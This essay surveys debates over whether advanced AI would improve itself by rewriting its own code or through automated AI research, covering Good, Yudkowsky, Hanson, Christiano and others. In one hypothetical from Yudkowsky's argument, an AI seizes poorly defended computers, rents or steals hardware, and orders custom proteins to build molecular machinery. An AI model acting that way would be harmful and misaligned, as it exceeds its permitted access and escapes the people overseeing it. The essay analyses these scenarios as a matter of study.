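# Would advanced AI improve itself by rewriting its own software or by doing AI research?

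## What self-improvement means and which parts of an AI can be changed

The idea that machine intelligence could improve itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

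Good's argument does not explain how one machine would improve the next. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use. He did mention two routes: a machine could design a new machine, or it could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He raised the second while discussing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He had made the same two suggestions in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he wrote that people could teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, or let it grow if it were too selfish to replace itself. In both passages his example of self-improvement is extra hardware, and neither describes a program that edits its own instructions.

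Later authors filled the gap in different ways. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with proposing that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes the same passage to mean that each generation of machines creates a more intelligent generation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closest to what Good wrote. It treats his idea as a feedback process in technological development, which need not involve a single program rewriting its own code.

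Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three levels that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. At the lowest, a system modifies itself without getting better at anything, as a computer virus does when it changes its own code to avoid detection. At the second, a system improves performance, but with diminishing returns, as when a program searches for better network designs using a search method that never changes. Only at the top level, "strong" recursive self-improvement, does the system also get better at improving itself. These levels apply whether the system edits itself or builds a successor. Which of these it does depends on what an AI system is made of.

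### The parts of a present-day AI

The current debate centres on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text. The program that runs such a network is comparatively short and does little except arithmetic. Nearly all the model's ability is in its weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic.

| Part | What it is | What a change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, up to a trillion or more in the largest models, that hold most of what the network can do | Usually more training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce errors or earn more reward. Direct editing requires knowing what the numbers do |
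| Architecture | The layout of the network, and the code that runs it | Rewriting the code is easy, but the old weights often do not fit the new layout, which then calls for new training |
| Training code and data | The procedure, texts, practice tasks and rewards that produce the weights | Ordinary programming and data work, whose effect on the model appears only after training |
| Scaffold | The code around the model that gives it prompts, tools and memory | Editing readable text and code. The effect comes at once, and the weights stay the same |
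| Chips | The hardware that trains and runs the model | Design, manufacture and installation |

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes how developers usually train a model. They first train a large network to predict text that humans wrote. They then train it further in several stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and an automatic signal rewards success. According to the report, these later stages have begun to use as much computation as the initial training, and then more. Once training is finished, developers freeze the network's weights. A model in use can reason at greater length, look things up and call on other programs, but the network itself does not change from one conversation to the next.

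This makes the phrase "rewriting its own code" ambiguous when applied to a language model. The scaffold is ordinary code that a model can read. The weights hold most of the ability, and they are a very long list of numbers with no comments or variable names. Older discussions of self-improving AI were often about a program whose intelligence was written out in instructions that it could inspect. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* lists the goal system separately, alongside hardware, learning and code. A language model has no separate goal system, and whatever goals it has are somewhere in the weights, mixed with everything else.

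### Self-rewriting and staged research

In self-rewriting, a system inspects and changes the program or network it is running on. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* gives the example of a model that detects, while doing AI research, that its working memory is too small for the job and edits that memory directly. The model would have to find what limits its memory, determine why the limit exists, and design a change that enlarges the memory without damaging anything else. If the edit succeeds, the same system continues its work and is better at finding the next edit.

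In staged research, AI systems do the work of human AI researchers and build successors step by step. Suppose a model has the same shortage of memory but cannot tell how its own network works. It might propose a change to the training procedure, such as a larger share of very long documents in the training data. It would train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare how well each recalls material from far back in a text. If the change helped, the model would test it at a larger scale and finally use it to train a successor. The original model's memory would not change, but the successor would have a better memory and would take over the research.

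Parts of this process already exist. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes that models generate training data for later models, evaluate the intermediate versions that developers save during training, and help steer training runs. This help alone is not recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI could do a growing share of the labour without the process ever becoming self-sustaining, and that a better component does not necessarily make a system a better researcher.

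### Other names for the difference

The term "recursive self-improvement" is now often used both for an AI rewriting its own software and for an AI doing AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a policy project, applies it to any AI system that can improve "its own architecture, training process, or underlying code" and then use the improved version to improve further. This definition includes both an AI that edits its own network and one that cleans up the training software for next year's model.

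Lermen objects that usage this broad departs from the term's original meaning. He reserves the term for an AI instance that improves itself by rewriting the cognitive algorithm it is running on, which is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main advocate of the self-rewriting picture, discussed in 2008. In Lermen's view, OpenAI's announced goal is different because it is AI-automated AI research. He argues that present systems have no special insight into their own workings, so automated researchers might mostly curate data, tune settings and improve practice tasks, much as human researchers do. A model might detect that its memory is inadequate without being able to work out how to enlarge it. Lermen expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, but he argues that some of the main consequences differ from those of self-rewriting, because automated research has slower feedback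 and the systems doing it do not understand what they are changing.

A commenter on Lermen's post suggested keeping the term "recursive self-improvement" and adding an adjective. In the "introspective" kind, an AI observes, understands and modifies its own cognitive processes. In the "extrospective" kind, AI systems automate the tasks of human researchers: reading the literature, forming hypotheses, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. In the introspective case, the same entity makes and receives the improvement, and the commenter added that this leaves outsiders less opportunity to monitor the change.

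A separate forum discussion distinguished "easy" from "hard" self-improvement. In the easy version, AIs replace human researchers and develop better AI. In the hard version, an AI uses some means other than adjusting its weights to turn itself into a more efficient system with exactly the same memories and goals. The example, which its author called completely unrealistic, was a language model that swaps one type of network layer for another without losing anything it has learned.

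The two pairs of terms are interchangeable in most conversations, but they differ in the case of a model that understands its own weights well enough to edit them one by one. Such editing is plainly introspective, but it doesn't meet the "hard" definition, which excludes changes to the values of weights. Self-rewriting, as used here, includes it because the weights are the natural thing to rewrite in a language model.

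Genewein and colleagues divide the subject along another line altogether. They ask what carries the improvement from one round to the next, and they find three mechanisms, each with a parallel in human history:

- Genetic improvement works through code and designs, including network architectures, training algorithms and chips. These correspond to DNA, with the difference that AI systems have rapid and fine-grained access to their own blueprints.
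- Memetic improvement works through data that saves later effort, such as proofs, software tools, notes and worked solutions. This corresponds to human culture.
- Cooperative improvement works through division of labour. Specialised agents use fewer resources, and the group puts the savings into growth and further specialisation.

Genewein and colleagues' example of the memetic kind is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its network suggests promising moves, a search looks ahead from those moves to find better ones, and training adjusts the network to suggest the better moves directly, so the next search starts from a stronger network. AlphaZero reached superhuman play this way while its design stayed fixed. They are more doubtful about the cooperative kind in present systems, where specialisation is often superficial and the gains often come from having many agents work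 in parallel.

This classification does not separate self-rewriting from staged research. A model that edits its own architecture and a model that designs a successor's architecture are both examples of genetic improvement. The three mechanisms do show how many things staged research can change. An AI that writes excellent training problems for the next model contributes to the loop even if it never edits the model's code. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the process refers back to itself, without claiming that one continuous individual does the improving.

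### Cases in between

In self-rewriting, a system changes itself and understands what it is changing. Several existing techniques have only one of these properties.

The clearest case of an AI rewriting itself is a model that edits its scaffold. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls the scaffold a "harness" and describes changes to it as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. An agent here is a model that works in a loop, using tools and observing the results. Such an agent can read its own instructions, notice that it keeps forgetting the results of earlier experiments, and add a file for recording them. It understands the edit and benefits from it immediately. But its neural network is unchanged, so it can improve only as much as better tools and instructions allow.

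Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A model can write those examples and start a fine-tuning job on its own weights. This changes the part of the system that matters most while keeping most of what it had learned, so it is fair to say that the model has changed itself. The model chooses the examples, but the training algorithm works out how to change each weight, as it does when human engineers are in charge. Chen and colleagues also describe test-time training, in which a system updates its weights while in use, in response to the current question or session. These updates last for a session, while changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

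The boundary between a changed system and a new one is also blurry. One participant in the discussion of "easy" and "hard" improvement asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The reply was that a new version keeps all the old one's memories and goals, whereas a successor starts training from scratch. Real cases can fall anywhere between the two, since developers often build a model by training an earlier one further.

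Staged research could also lead to self-rewriting. Lermen thinks it probably will eventually, for example because automated researchers discover architectures that are easier to interpret. Commenters on his post imagined a model that examines millions of small circuits in its own network and adjusts each one to improve performance. Such a model would be doing research and rewriting itself at the same time.

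Self-rewriting and staged research can each happen with or without close human involvement. A self-editing scaffold could be closely supervised, for example, and a research laboratory could be fully automated. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person reviews each change, systems in which an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcome, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work they survey belongs to the second group and improves a system against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests.

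### Takeoff, alignment and the word "instantly"

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines a slow takeoff in which some people are still smarter than AI systems fifty years after those systems reach the level of an average person. Recursive self-improvement does not by definition imply a fast takeoff. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, allows for either a "hard" (fast) or "soft" (slow) takeoff.

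People who think an AI would become superintelligent by rewriting itself expect this to take a short time, perhaps days or hours, though their view is sometimes summarised as "instantly". Even a program that understood itself perfectly would need computation to find each change, and more to check it. Good used "explosive" in a milder sense. He explained in a note to his 1962 essay that he meant far faster than has ever occurred in any science, and in the essay he expected medicine to make giant strides every month.

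Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The length of takeoff matters for alignment because a short takeoff leaves people little time to notice and correct a mistake. In staged research, the AI that builds each successor and the humans in charge also face the problem again every time.

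## The case that an AI would rewrite itself and improve very fast

Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in blog posts in late 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's informal word for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities. He predicted that a single AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours, and that it could then quickly develop technology that would take humans decades.

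He had in mind a seed AI, his term for an AI designed to understand and modify itself. He compared a new seed AI to a baby. It would make no progress on its own, so its programmers would have to do most of the work at first. Eventually its improvements would be large enough to lead to others, and it would then need the programmers less and less.

### Designer and design

Yudkowsky divides the work behind any solved problem into five levels. For an engineer who designs a bridge, they are roughly these:

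- The object level is the problem itself, in this case the design of the bridge.
- Knowledge is what the engineer knows about the subject, such as how gravity acts on a structure.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method.
- The cognitive level is the brain circuitry that does the thinking.
- The metacognitive level is whatever built that circuitry. In humans this was natural selection.

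Human progress has changed what people know, how they find things out and what they build. Farming fed more people, so some could specialise in making discoveries, and science made discovery more efficient. But none of this rewrote the circuitry of the brain. Yudkowsky thinks people underrate that circuitry because they can't observe it. Nobody can feel how well their brain stores memories, or work out what a better method would do for them. He suggests looking at a chimpanzee to see what a difference in circuitry does.

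A human scientist who discovers how memory works cannot install the discovery in their own brain, but an AI could install a similar discovery in its own code. Suppose a programmer asks an advanced AI to write a chess program. The AI uses its knowledge and its thinking algorithms to write it, and its own design stays the same. The programmer then asks for a better algorithm for storing and recalling memories, which is something the AI itself relies on. If it finds a better one, it can install it and will have a better memory when it starts on the next improvement. In Yudkowsky's terms, the object level and the metacognitive level have become the same thing.

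Several readers replied that humanity was already improving itself through culture, through computers that help design better computers, or through people choosing intelligent partners. Yudkowsky answered that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code are different processes, and that people should accept this before arguing about whether the results would be similar. He added that choosing an intelligent partner only puts more pressure on one trait, since nobody chooses a partner for a slightly mutated visual cortex that might make a useful mutation possible later.

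### Why he expected the loop to stall or explode

Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of feedback with a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. After thirty years, an owner who keeps the payments in a drawer has $400, while one who spends each payment on more bonds at the same rate has about $1,745. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the first case as *y* = *mt*, where *y* is the total return, *t* is time and *m* is a constant. The second is d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so the total grows faster as it gets larger. The solution is the exponential curve *y* = e^(*mt*).

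Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why past trends might be a poor guide to self-improving AI, though he did not think such equations could describe one. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of human ancestors, and it improved their brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. Human brains then stayed much the same while people improved their knowledge and technology exponentially, or a little faster. An AI that rewrites itself would change the system making the improvements, so he expected the curve of progress to change sharply.

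An AI that rewrites itself could make itself worse. Yudkowsky also gives examples of programs that improved themselves and then stopped. Running an optimising compiler, a program that turns other programs into faster machine code, on itself can make it perhaps 50 per cent faster, but a second run improves nothing further. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. It made some useful changes and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky argues that both programs stalled because they were far weaker designers than the people who wrote them and had few opportunities for improvement to begin with.

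An AI would improve itself at a pace that seems normal to people only if each improvement were harder to find than the last by just enough to cancel out the AI's growing ability. Otherwise, its progress would either stall or explode. Yudkowsky called this condition the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was very unlikely to meet it. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* reprints a summary from LessWrong's wiki that describes the likelihood of anything resembling human-scale progress as "unbelievably low".

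His main evidence that improvements would not rapidly get harder comes from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. If blind mutation and selection could keep improving brains up to the human level, he saw no reason why an intelligent designer would get stuck there. This is fairly good evidence that there was no barrier below the human level, but weaker evidence about what lies above it or how hard the same steps are for an engineer. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls a short version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and accepts that difficulty almost certainly follows a different curve for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers.

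One commenter also questioned the keyhole argument, asking how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff lasting six months when he had written that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that these were separate problems. Astronomers might be unable to predict an asteroid's exact path but still able to estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. He added that human timescales are a small part of the range of possible timescales, just as temperatures suitable for life are rare in the universe.

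A later commenter correctly pointed out that *m* in the equation can take any value, so the equation fits both fast and slow growth. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year also follows an exponential curve. The equation shows that reinvesting the proceeds produces faster growth than spending them, but the claim that takeoff would happen within weeks needs a separate argument about speed.

### Where the speed would come from

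One of several such arguments in *Hard Takeoff* concerns a sudden gain in computing power. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a larger cluster. Even if its software used the new machines so poorly that 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement to the code would also run on 10,000 times the hardware. Yudkowsky compares the five million years or so that evolution took to make the brains of human ancestors five times as large with the five minutes in which a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware.

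Another argument is about the speed of individual steps. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times per second, while the processors of 2008 carried out about two billion steps per second. Yudkowsky suspected that people did not know how to use such fast machines for thinking. If someone learned how, high-quality thought might jump to computer speed all at once.

He expected the largest jump, "the real FOOM", to start when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, and not just edit its own source code. An AI that could do this could also do the work of a human AI researcher and design a successor, so his view is closer to staged research than its reputation suggests. One commenter observed that if the explosion can't start until such an AI exists, people might have years or even decades of warning.

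By 2013 Yudkowsky thought a less capable AI might be enough. His middle estimate was an AI well beyond an improved compiler but well short of a very fast version of the mathematician John von Neumann. Such an AI might have worse ideas than human computer scientists but try many more of them. It could also use each gain immediately, whereas the intelligence of *Homo erectus* did not guide its next mutations. He also allowed that an AI might contribute almost nothing until it could do computer science as well as people can, just as mice would have a hard time modifying mice better than chance.

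In the 2013 version of the argument, an AI project run by a hedge fund, a university, a government or a company such as Google reaches a point where one improvement leads to another without levelling off. The AI gets large gains from better software and from computers that it can rent or steal. It does not wait for anyone to build a chip factory, because quick gains are worth much more when they can go straight into further improvement. Yudkowsky's example is a choice between multiplying ability by 100 in a year and multiplying it by 1.001 in an hour. Repeated every hour for a year, the smaller gain compounds to a factor of more than 6,000.

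In this story, the AI eventually learns to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom-made ones from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and it was a specialised program that could not improve itself. Predicting protein structures, at least, did not require the great general ability it was supposed to be a sign of.

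Yudkowsky's range of timescales also widened. In his 2008 posts, he wrote of weeks or hours, and in *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December of that year, he expected a cascade of improvements to take the AI close to the limits of its current hardware. In 2013 he wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He included seconds because a processor can carry out billions of sequential steps per second.

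### The number *k*

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses a number from nuclear physics, *k*, to describe when self-improvement keeps going. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In physics, *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in the current one. In AI, it is the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

Suppose each improvement leads to *k* more on average. If *k* is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before. At *k* = 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 improvements including the first. If *k* is above 1, each round is larger, and the total grows without limit until *k* falls below 1.

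| *k* | Improvements in the 10th round after the first improvement | Improvements in the 50th round | Total after 50 rounds, including the first improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | about 10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 51 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | about 1,280 |

A small change in *k* around 1 therefore makes an enormous difference. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that the nuclear analogy is about this effect, not about how much more powerful atomic bombs were than earlier explosives. A pile of uranium does very little as people add to it, until it reaches a critical size and the reaction runs much faster than the work of assembling the pile.

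Yudkowsky uses *k* to describe three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 and self-improvement peters out. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up growth, much as past inventions did. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. An "intelligence explosion" requires both *k* far above 1 and short rounds of self-improvement.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that *k* doesn't measure how long each round takes, so that judged by *k* alone, a bank account would be more explosive than a large pile of uranium. At *k* = 1.1, an AI that completes a round every hour reaches the fiftieth round in about two days, while one that completes a round every six months takes 25 years.

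Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, doubts that *k* = 1 is an important threshold, because he thinks *k* will be above 1 well before takeoff, while people are still doing much of the research. He expects AI systems to improve AI at about the pace human researchers had reached when the systems took over the research.

Yudkowsky's main example supports the commenter's point about time. The physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor of this kind in Chicago in 1942, with a *k* of 1.0006. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. The reaction needed these late neutrons to grow, so it doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi was able to shut it down after 28 minutes. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second,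 about 1,200 times as fast.

Yudkowsky therefore specifies that an explosive AI must be "prompt" supercritical, with rounds that need no slow outside step such as building a factory. The objection about time does not refute the paper, but much of the argument depends on the rounds being prompt. The number *k* applies equally to an AI that rewrites itself and to a series of AIs that build successors. Yudkowsky's 2013 definition of self-improvement includes both, along with building better chip factories and earning money to rent servers. But for rounds to last minutes or hours, an AI would have to make large gains from changes that take effect at once, and the most obvious candidate is a direct edit to its own program.

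### The Gödel machine

Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest design in 2003. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements in a formal system can refer to that system.

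A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for mathematical proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its complete code, the available information about its surroundings and the goal it has to maximise. For each possible change to the code, the proof searcher looks for a proof that making the change now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The machine makes a change only when it has such a proof. It can replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher, so it can get better at finding later improvements.

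Comparing a rewrite with continued searching stops the machine from accepting a mediocre change when waiting for a better one would be worth more. Schmidhuber concluded that, if the machine's axioms are correct, every rewrite it makes is the best choice available to it.

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that a change will help, so its improvement is not guaranteed to be fast. Even if it finds a memory algorithm that does better in every test, it cannot install the algorithm without such a proof. For complicated programs in an uncertain world, a proof may take impossibly long to find or may not exist. In 2008 Yudkowsky accepted the Gödel machine as a true case of a system improving its own metacognitive level, but he thought that Schmidhuber underestimated the difficulty and that some of Schmidhuber's suggestions might leave part of the system protected from change. One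 difficulty, related to keeping goals intact, is whether a system that relies on proof can trust the reasoning of its later versions.

### Objections from 2008

Readers of Yudkowsky's first post on the subject raised most of the objections that people still discuss. One wrote that nobody can swap parts of a running program and expect it to work unless the program is trivial. A program with neatly separated parts would avoid the problem, but he thought such programs were inefficient and that early AIs would not be built that way. He expected self-modification to produce "far more dead AIs than live ones" and a slow takeoff.

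Other readers answered that telephone switches and network routers already replaced parts of their software while running, and that an AI could restart itself if necessary. Yudkowsky added that an AI with insight into its own algorithms would not make random changes and test them, as evolution does. But he agreed that a badly written AI might be the kind of mess the commenter described. It would lack the insight to do better than chance, and would "probably stay inert".

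Another commenter argued that knowledge speeds up its own growth only when people spread it to new fields. Within a single field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, each further step takes far more effort than the last. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would be working in a single field, so it would soon slow down. One reader replied that the computer industry's output had doubled faster than its investment. Yudkowsky argued that the result depends on the method. A chess program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing for steady gains, whereas human players seem to improve roughly in line with their hours of study, because they learn the regularities of the game. He also asked for a plausible source of negative feedback other than diminishing returns. The example he could think of was bureaucracy, which slows economic growth, but he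 saw no reason for an AI to put up with it.

The commenter would call an explosion probable, but he said Yudkowsky would need equations with numbers to call it almost inevitable. That criticism still seems fair, because the examples from chess and chips show that returns vary with the field and the method, but don't show which kind of return a self-improving AI would get.

A professional programmer asked what it meant for the AI to write a "better" memory algorithm. A new one might store memories well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly. He knew of few standard algorithms that he would expect to improve much. Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed AI would know what its memory was for and how much each use of it contributed to its goals, so it could weigh one advantage against another. He conceded that without such insight, it would be harder for the AI to rewrite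 itself, and its progress "would probably be dominated by human programmers pushing it along".

The argument for fast self-improvement therefore depends on the AI understanding its own workings. Yudkowsky assumed that a successful AI would understand itself, but a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* doubted it. He suspected that a real AI's program would be small and that humans would already have optimised it well, while the mind itself would be a vast collection of numbers and connections produced by learning. The AI could improve the program only slightly and might be unable to reorganise the numbers. It could still build a better AI, "but the 'self' part might not work". This description fits today's language models well, because their weights are very hard to interpret.

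### What the argument was for

After neural networks overtook other approaches, critics asked why Yudkowsky and his colleagues had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) defends them on historical grounds. The essay gives the views of Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He says that around 2008 most people either ignored advanced AI or claimed that it was impossible, that it could not go far beyond humans, or that growth would continue as usual. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expected computing power to keep following its old trend even after AI could contribute to the research. Yudkowsky and his colleagues used recursive self-improvement to answer such claims. Soares says the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would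 leave humans far behind, and that it did not matter much whether that AI was a seed AI.

Soares believes that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess in those years, though not a certainty. Since nothing worked well at the time, it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. If they did understand it, they could build a small, clean AI and leave it to improve itself. Instead, people produced a lot of intelligence by brute force without understanding much about it. Soares admits that MIRI was slow to see how far neural networks might go. In January 2015, he put the chance that they would lead all the way to general AI at 10 to 40 per cent.

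He now thinks the first general AI might be so complicated that it becomes dangerous before it can work out how to improve itself, but he still gives self-improvement a decent chance of playing an important early role. In his view, AlphaZero showed that AI can quickly surpass accumulated human knowledge, and was a more extreme case than Yudkowsky had predicted. That is true of board games, but AlphaZero's design stayed fixed while it learned, so its success is stronger evidence that AI can surpass people than that an AI can rewrite itself.

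One reader replied that the essay gave a misleading picture of the past, because MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, intended to build a seed AI. The reader pointed to the institute's website from around 2006 and to a live debate with Hanson in 2011, in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". Its members were therefore planning for self-rewriting as well as using the idea to show sceptics that AI could surpass humans, so the reply contradicts only part of the essay. But it makes it hard to treat seed AI as a side issue in the early argument.

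In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, because training produces them and nobody designs their inner workings in detail. The danger they describe no longer depends on a small program that understands itself.

### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in his 2025 series *Foom & Doom* that a fast takeoff could still come from a system other than a language model. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. He thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple learning method that researchers have yet to discover, and that an AI based on it could be far more efficient than current systems.

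Language models imitate an enormous amount of human writing, which makes them useful long before they can match people at everything. An AI that had to work things out for itself would lack this advantage. It might look like a minor research project until its learning method worked nearly as well as the brain's, and by then it might need little further research to reach superintelligence. People would see few of the intermediate stages they have seen with language models.

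Improvement in this scenario would be as fast as in the 2008 picture, but mostly because little work would remain once someone had found the right method. The jump would come even if the AI never edited itself. An AI could study and rewrite a compact learning algorithm more easily than a trillion weights, although what the algorithm had learned could be just as hard to read. Byrnes's case depends on a method that nobody has found yet, and the success of language models is only indirect evidence about how a system using that method would behave.

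## The case that AI would improve through research, in stages

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, agreed that machines would help to improve machines but disagreed about where most improvement comes from. In his view, technology advances through many innovations from across an economy, and no single project makes enough of them to leave everyone else behind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares this view with the Industrial Revolution. Better gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. The world had changed after some decades, but industrialisation did not happen at any single moment.

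Yudkowsky thought fairly simple algorithms could improve on the human brain, so an AI project would not have to collect crucial parts from all over the economy. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, human brains scanned and run as software. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, and Alexander thinks this makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. But the claim about innovation doesn't depend on emulations, and later writers have made similar claims about machine learning.

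One of them is K. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology. His essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* starts from the tools that AI researchers use. To train a neural network, a program must calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for each new kind of network, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Software such as Theano then automated this step, which let many more people try new designs. Other tools now search for network layouts, write faster code for chips, or choose the settings for a training run. The better methods for choosing settings often need about a tenth of the computation needed to try every combination.

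In Drexler's account, thousands of specialised tools each make some part of research easier, and researchers connect them into larger automated workflows. Many of these tools are themselves AI systems, and the research they speed up also improves them. Drexler rejects the older image of a monolithic machine that modifies itself. He expects the removal of each bottleneck to make a small difference, and the combined effect of removing them all to be revolutionary. He thinks all research tasks will eventually be automated.

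Drexler's examples show that AI can speed up AI research even when no single system can do all of it. They are weaker evidence that the work will stay divided among specialised tools. He accepts that language models can already understand tasks, operate other tools and judge results. A company could give all these jobs to copies of a single model, and most recent accounts of automated research assume companies will.

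### AI research as one activity among many

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to develop than the technology itself, so somebody will develop the worse version first. He therefore expected someone to build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is superb at it. The mediocre AI would speed up research, so the superb one would arrive in a field that is already moving quickly and would make less of a sudden difference.

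He developed the argument in 2022, in a long reply to Soares's defence of the early work on self-improvement. Improving AI is one of the things people do, alongside medicine, law and engineering. If AI systems become about as good as people in general, they should surpass people at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. He expected a wide spread around that date. He suggested that AI would be superhuman at 15 to 60 per cent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, though he admitted the range was made up.

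Christiano then contrasted his own expectations with what he took Yudkowsky and Soares to believe:

| | Christiano's picture | The picture he attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Early contributions | AI takes over parts of research while people still add value in others, so progress speeds up over a period of years | AI rapidly improves the parts of its own design that it can, then slows down because it still depends on parts that people designed |
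| Turning point | No single threshold matters much | AI becomes able to improve enough of its design to keep accelerating without people, possibly because of one innovation |
| The world just before takeoff | AI is already doing remarkable things in other fields, and AI research is a very important part of the economy | People still do most of the research, and the world is fairly similar to today's |
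| Kind of improvement | Ordinary AI research, which other firms can use | Changes very unlike ordinary research, which other laboratories can't easily use |
| Forecasting | The rate of progress under human researchers is a reasonable guide to takeoff | Takeoff is very short compared with the time human-driven progress takes |

Christiano thought the evidence increasingly favoured his view. Yudkowsky had often argued that people program very badly relative to their general intelligence because they lack a "codic cortex", a brain region specialised for code as the visual cortex is for sight. An AI with something like one might therefore be far better at programming than at other work. Christiano replied that the models which actually write code learn to do so with human tools and in human styles. He expected automated researchers to work in much the same way, trying many things and taking small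 steps, and he offered to make numerical predictions about this.

His claim about timing is less certain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also expect AI to improve through research, but they think companies may well automate AI research before most other work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, and many of its results are easy to measure. AI companies also know their own work better than they know other industries' work, and they gain a large advantage from automating it. If Chan, Winter and colleagues are right, people might see fewer dramatic changes in the rest of the economy before AI research speeds up.

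Soares did not fully accept the view Christiano had attributed to him. He thought the important threshold might be whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, and that an AI could cross it without improving itself. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had sometimes confused that threshold with the one for self-improvement. Another participant argued that scientific ability tends to arrive all at once, because human brains did not evolve separate parts for astrophysics and biochemistry, and once people could do one science, they could do the rest.

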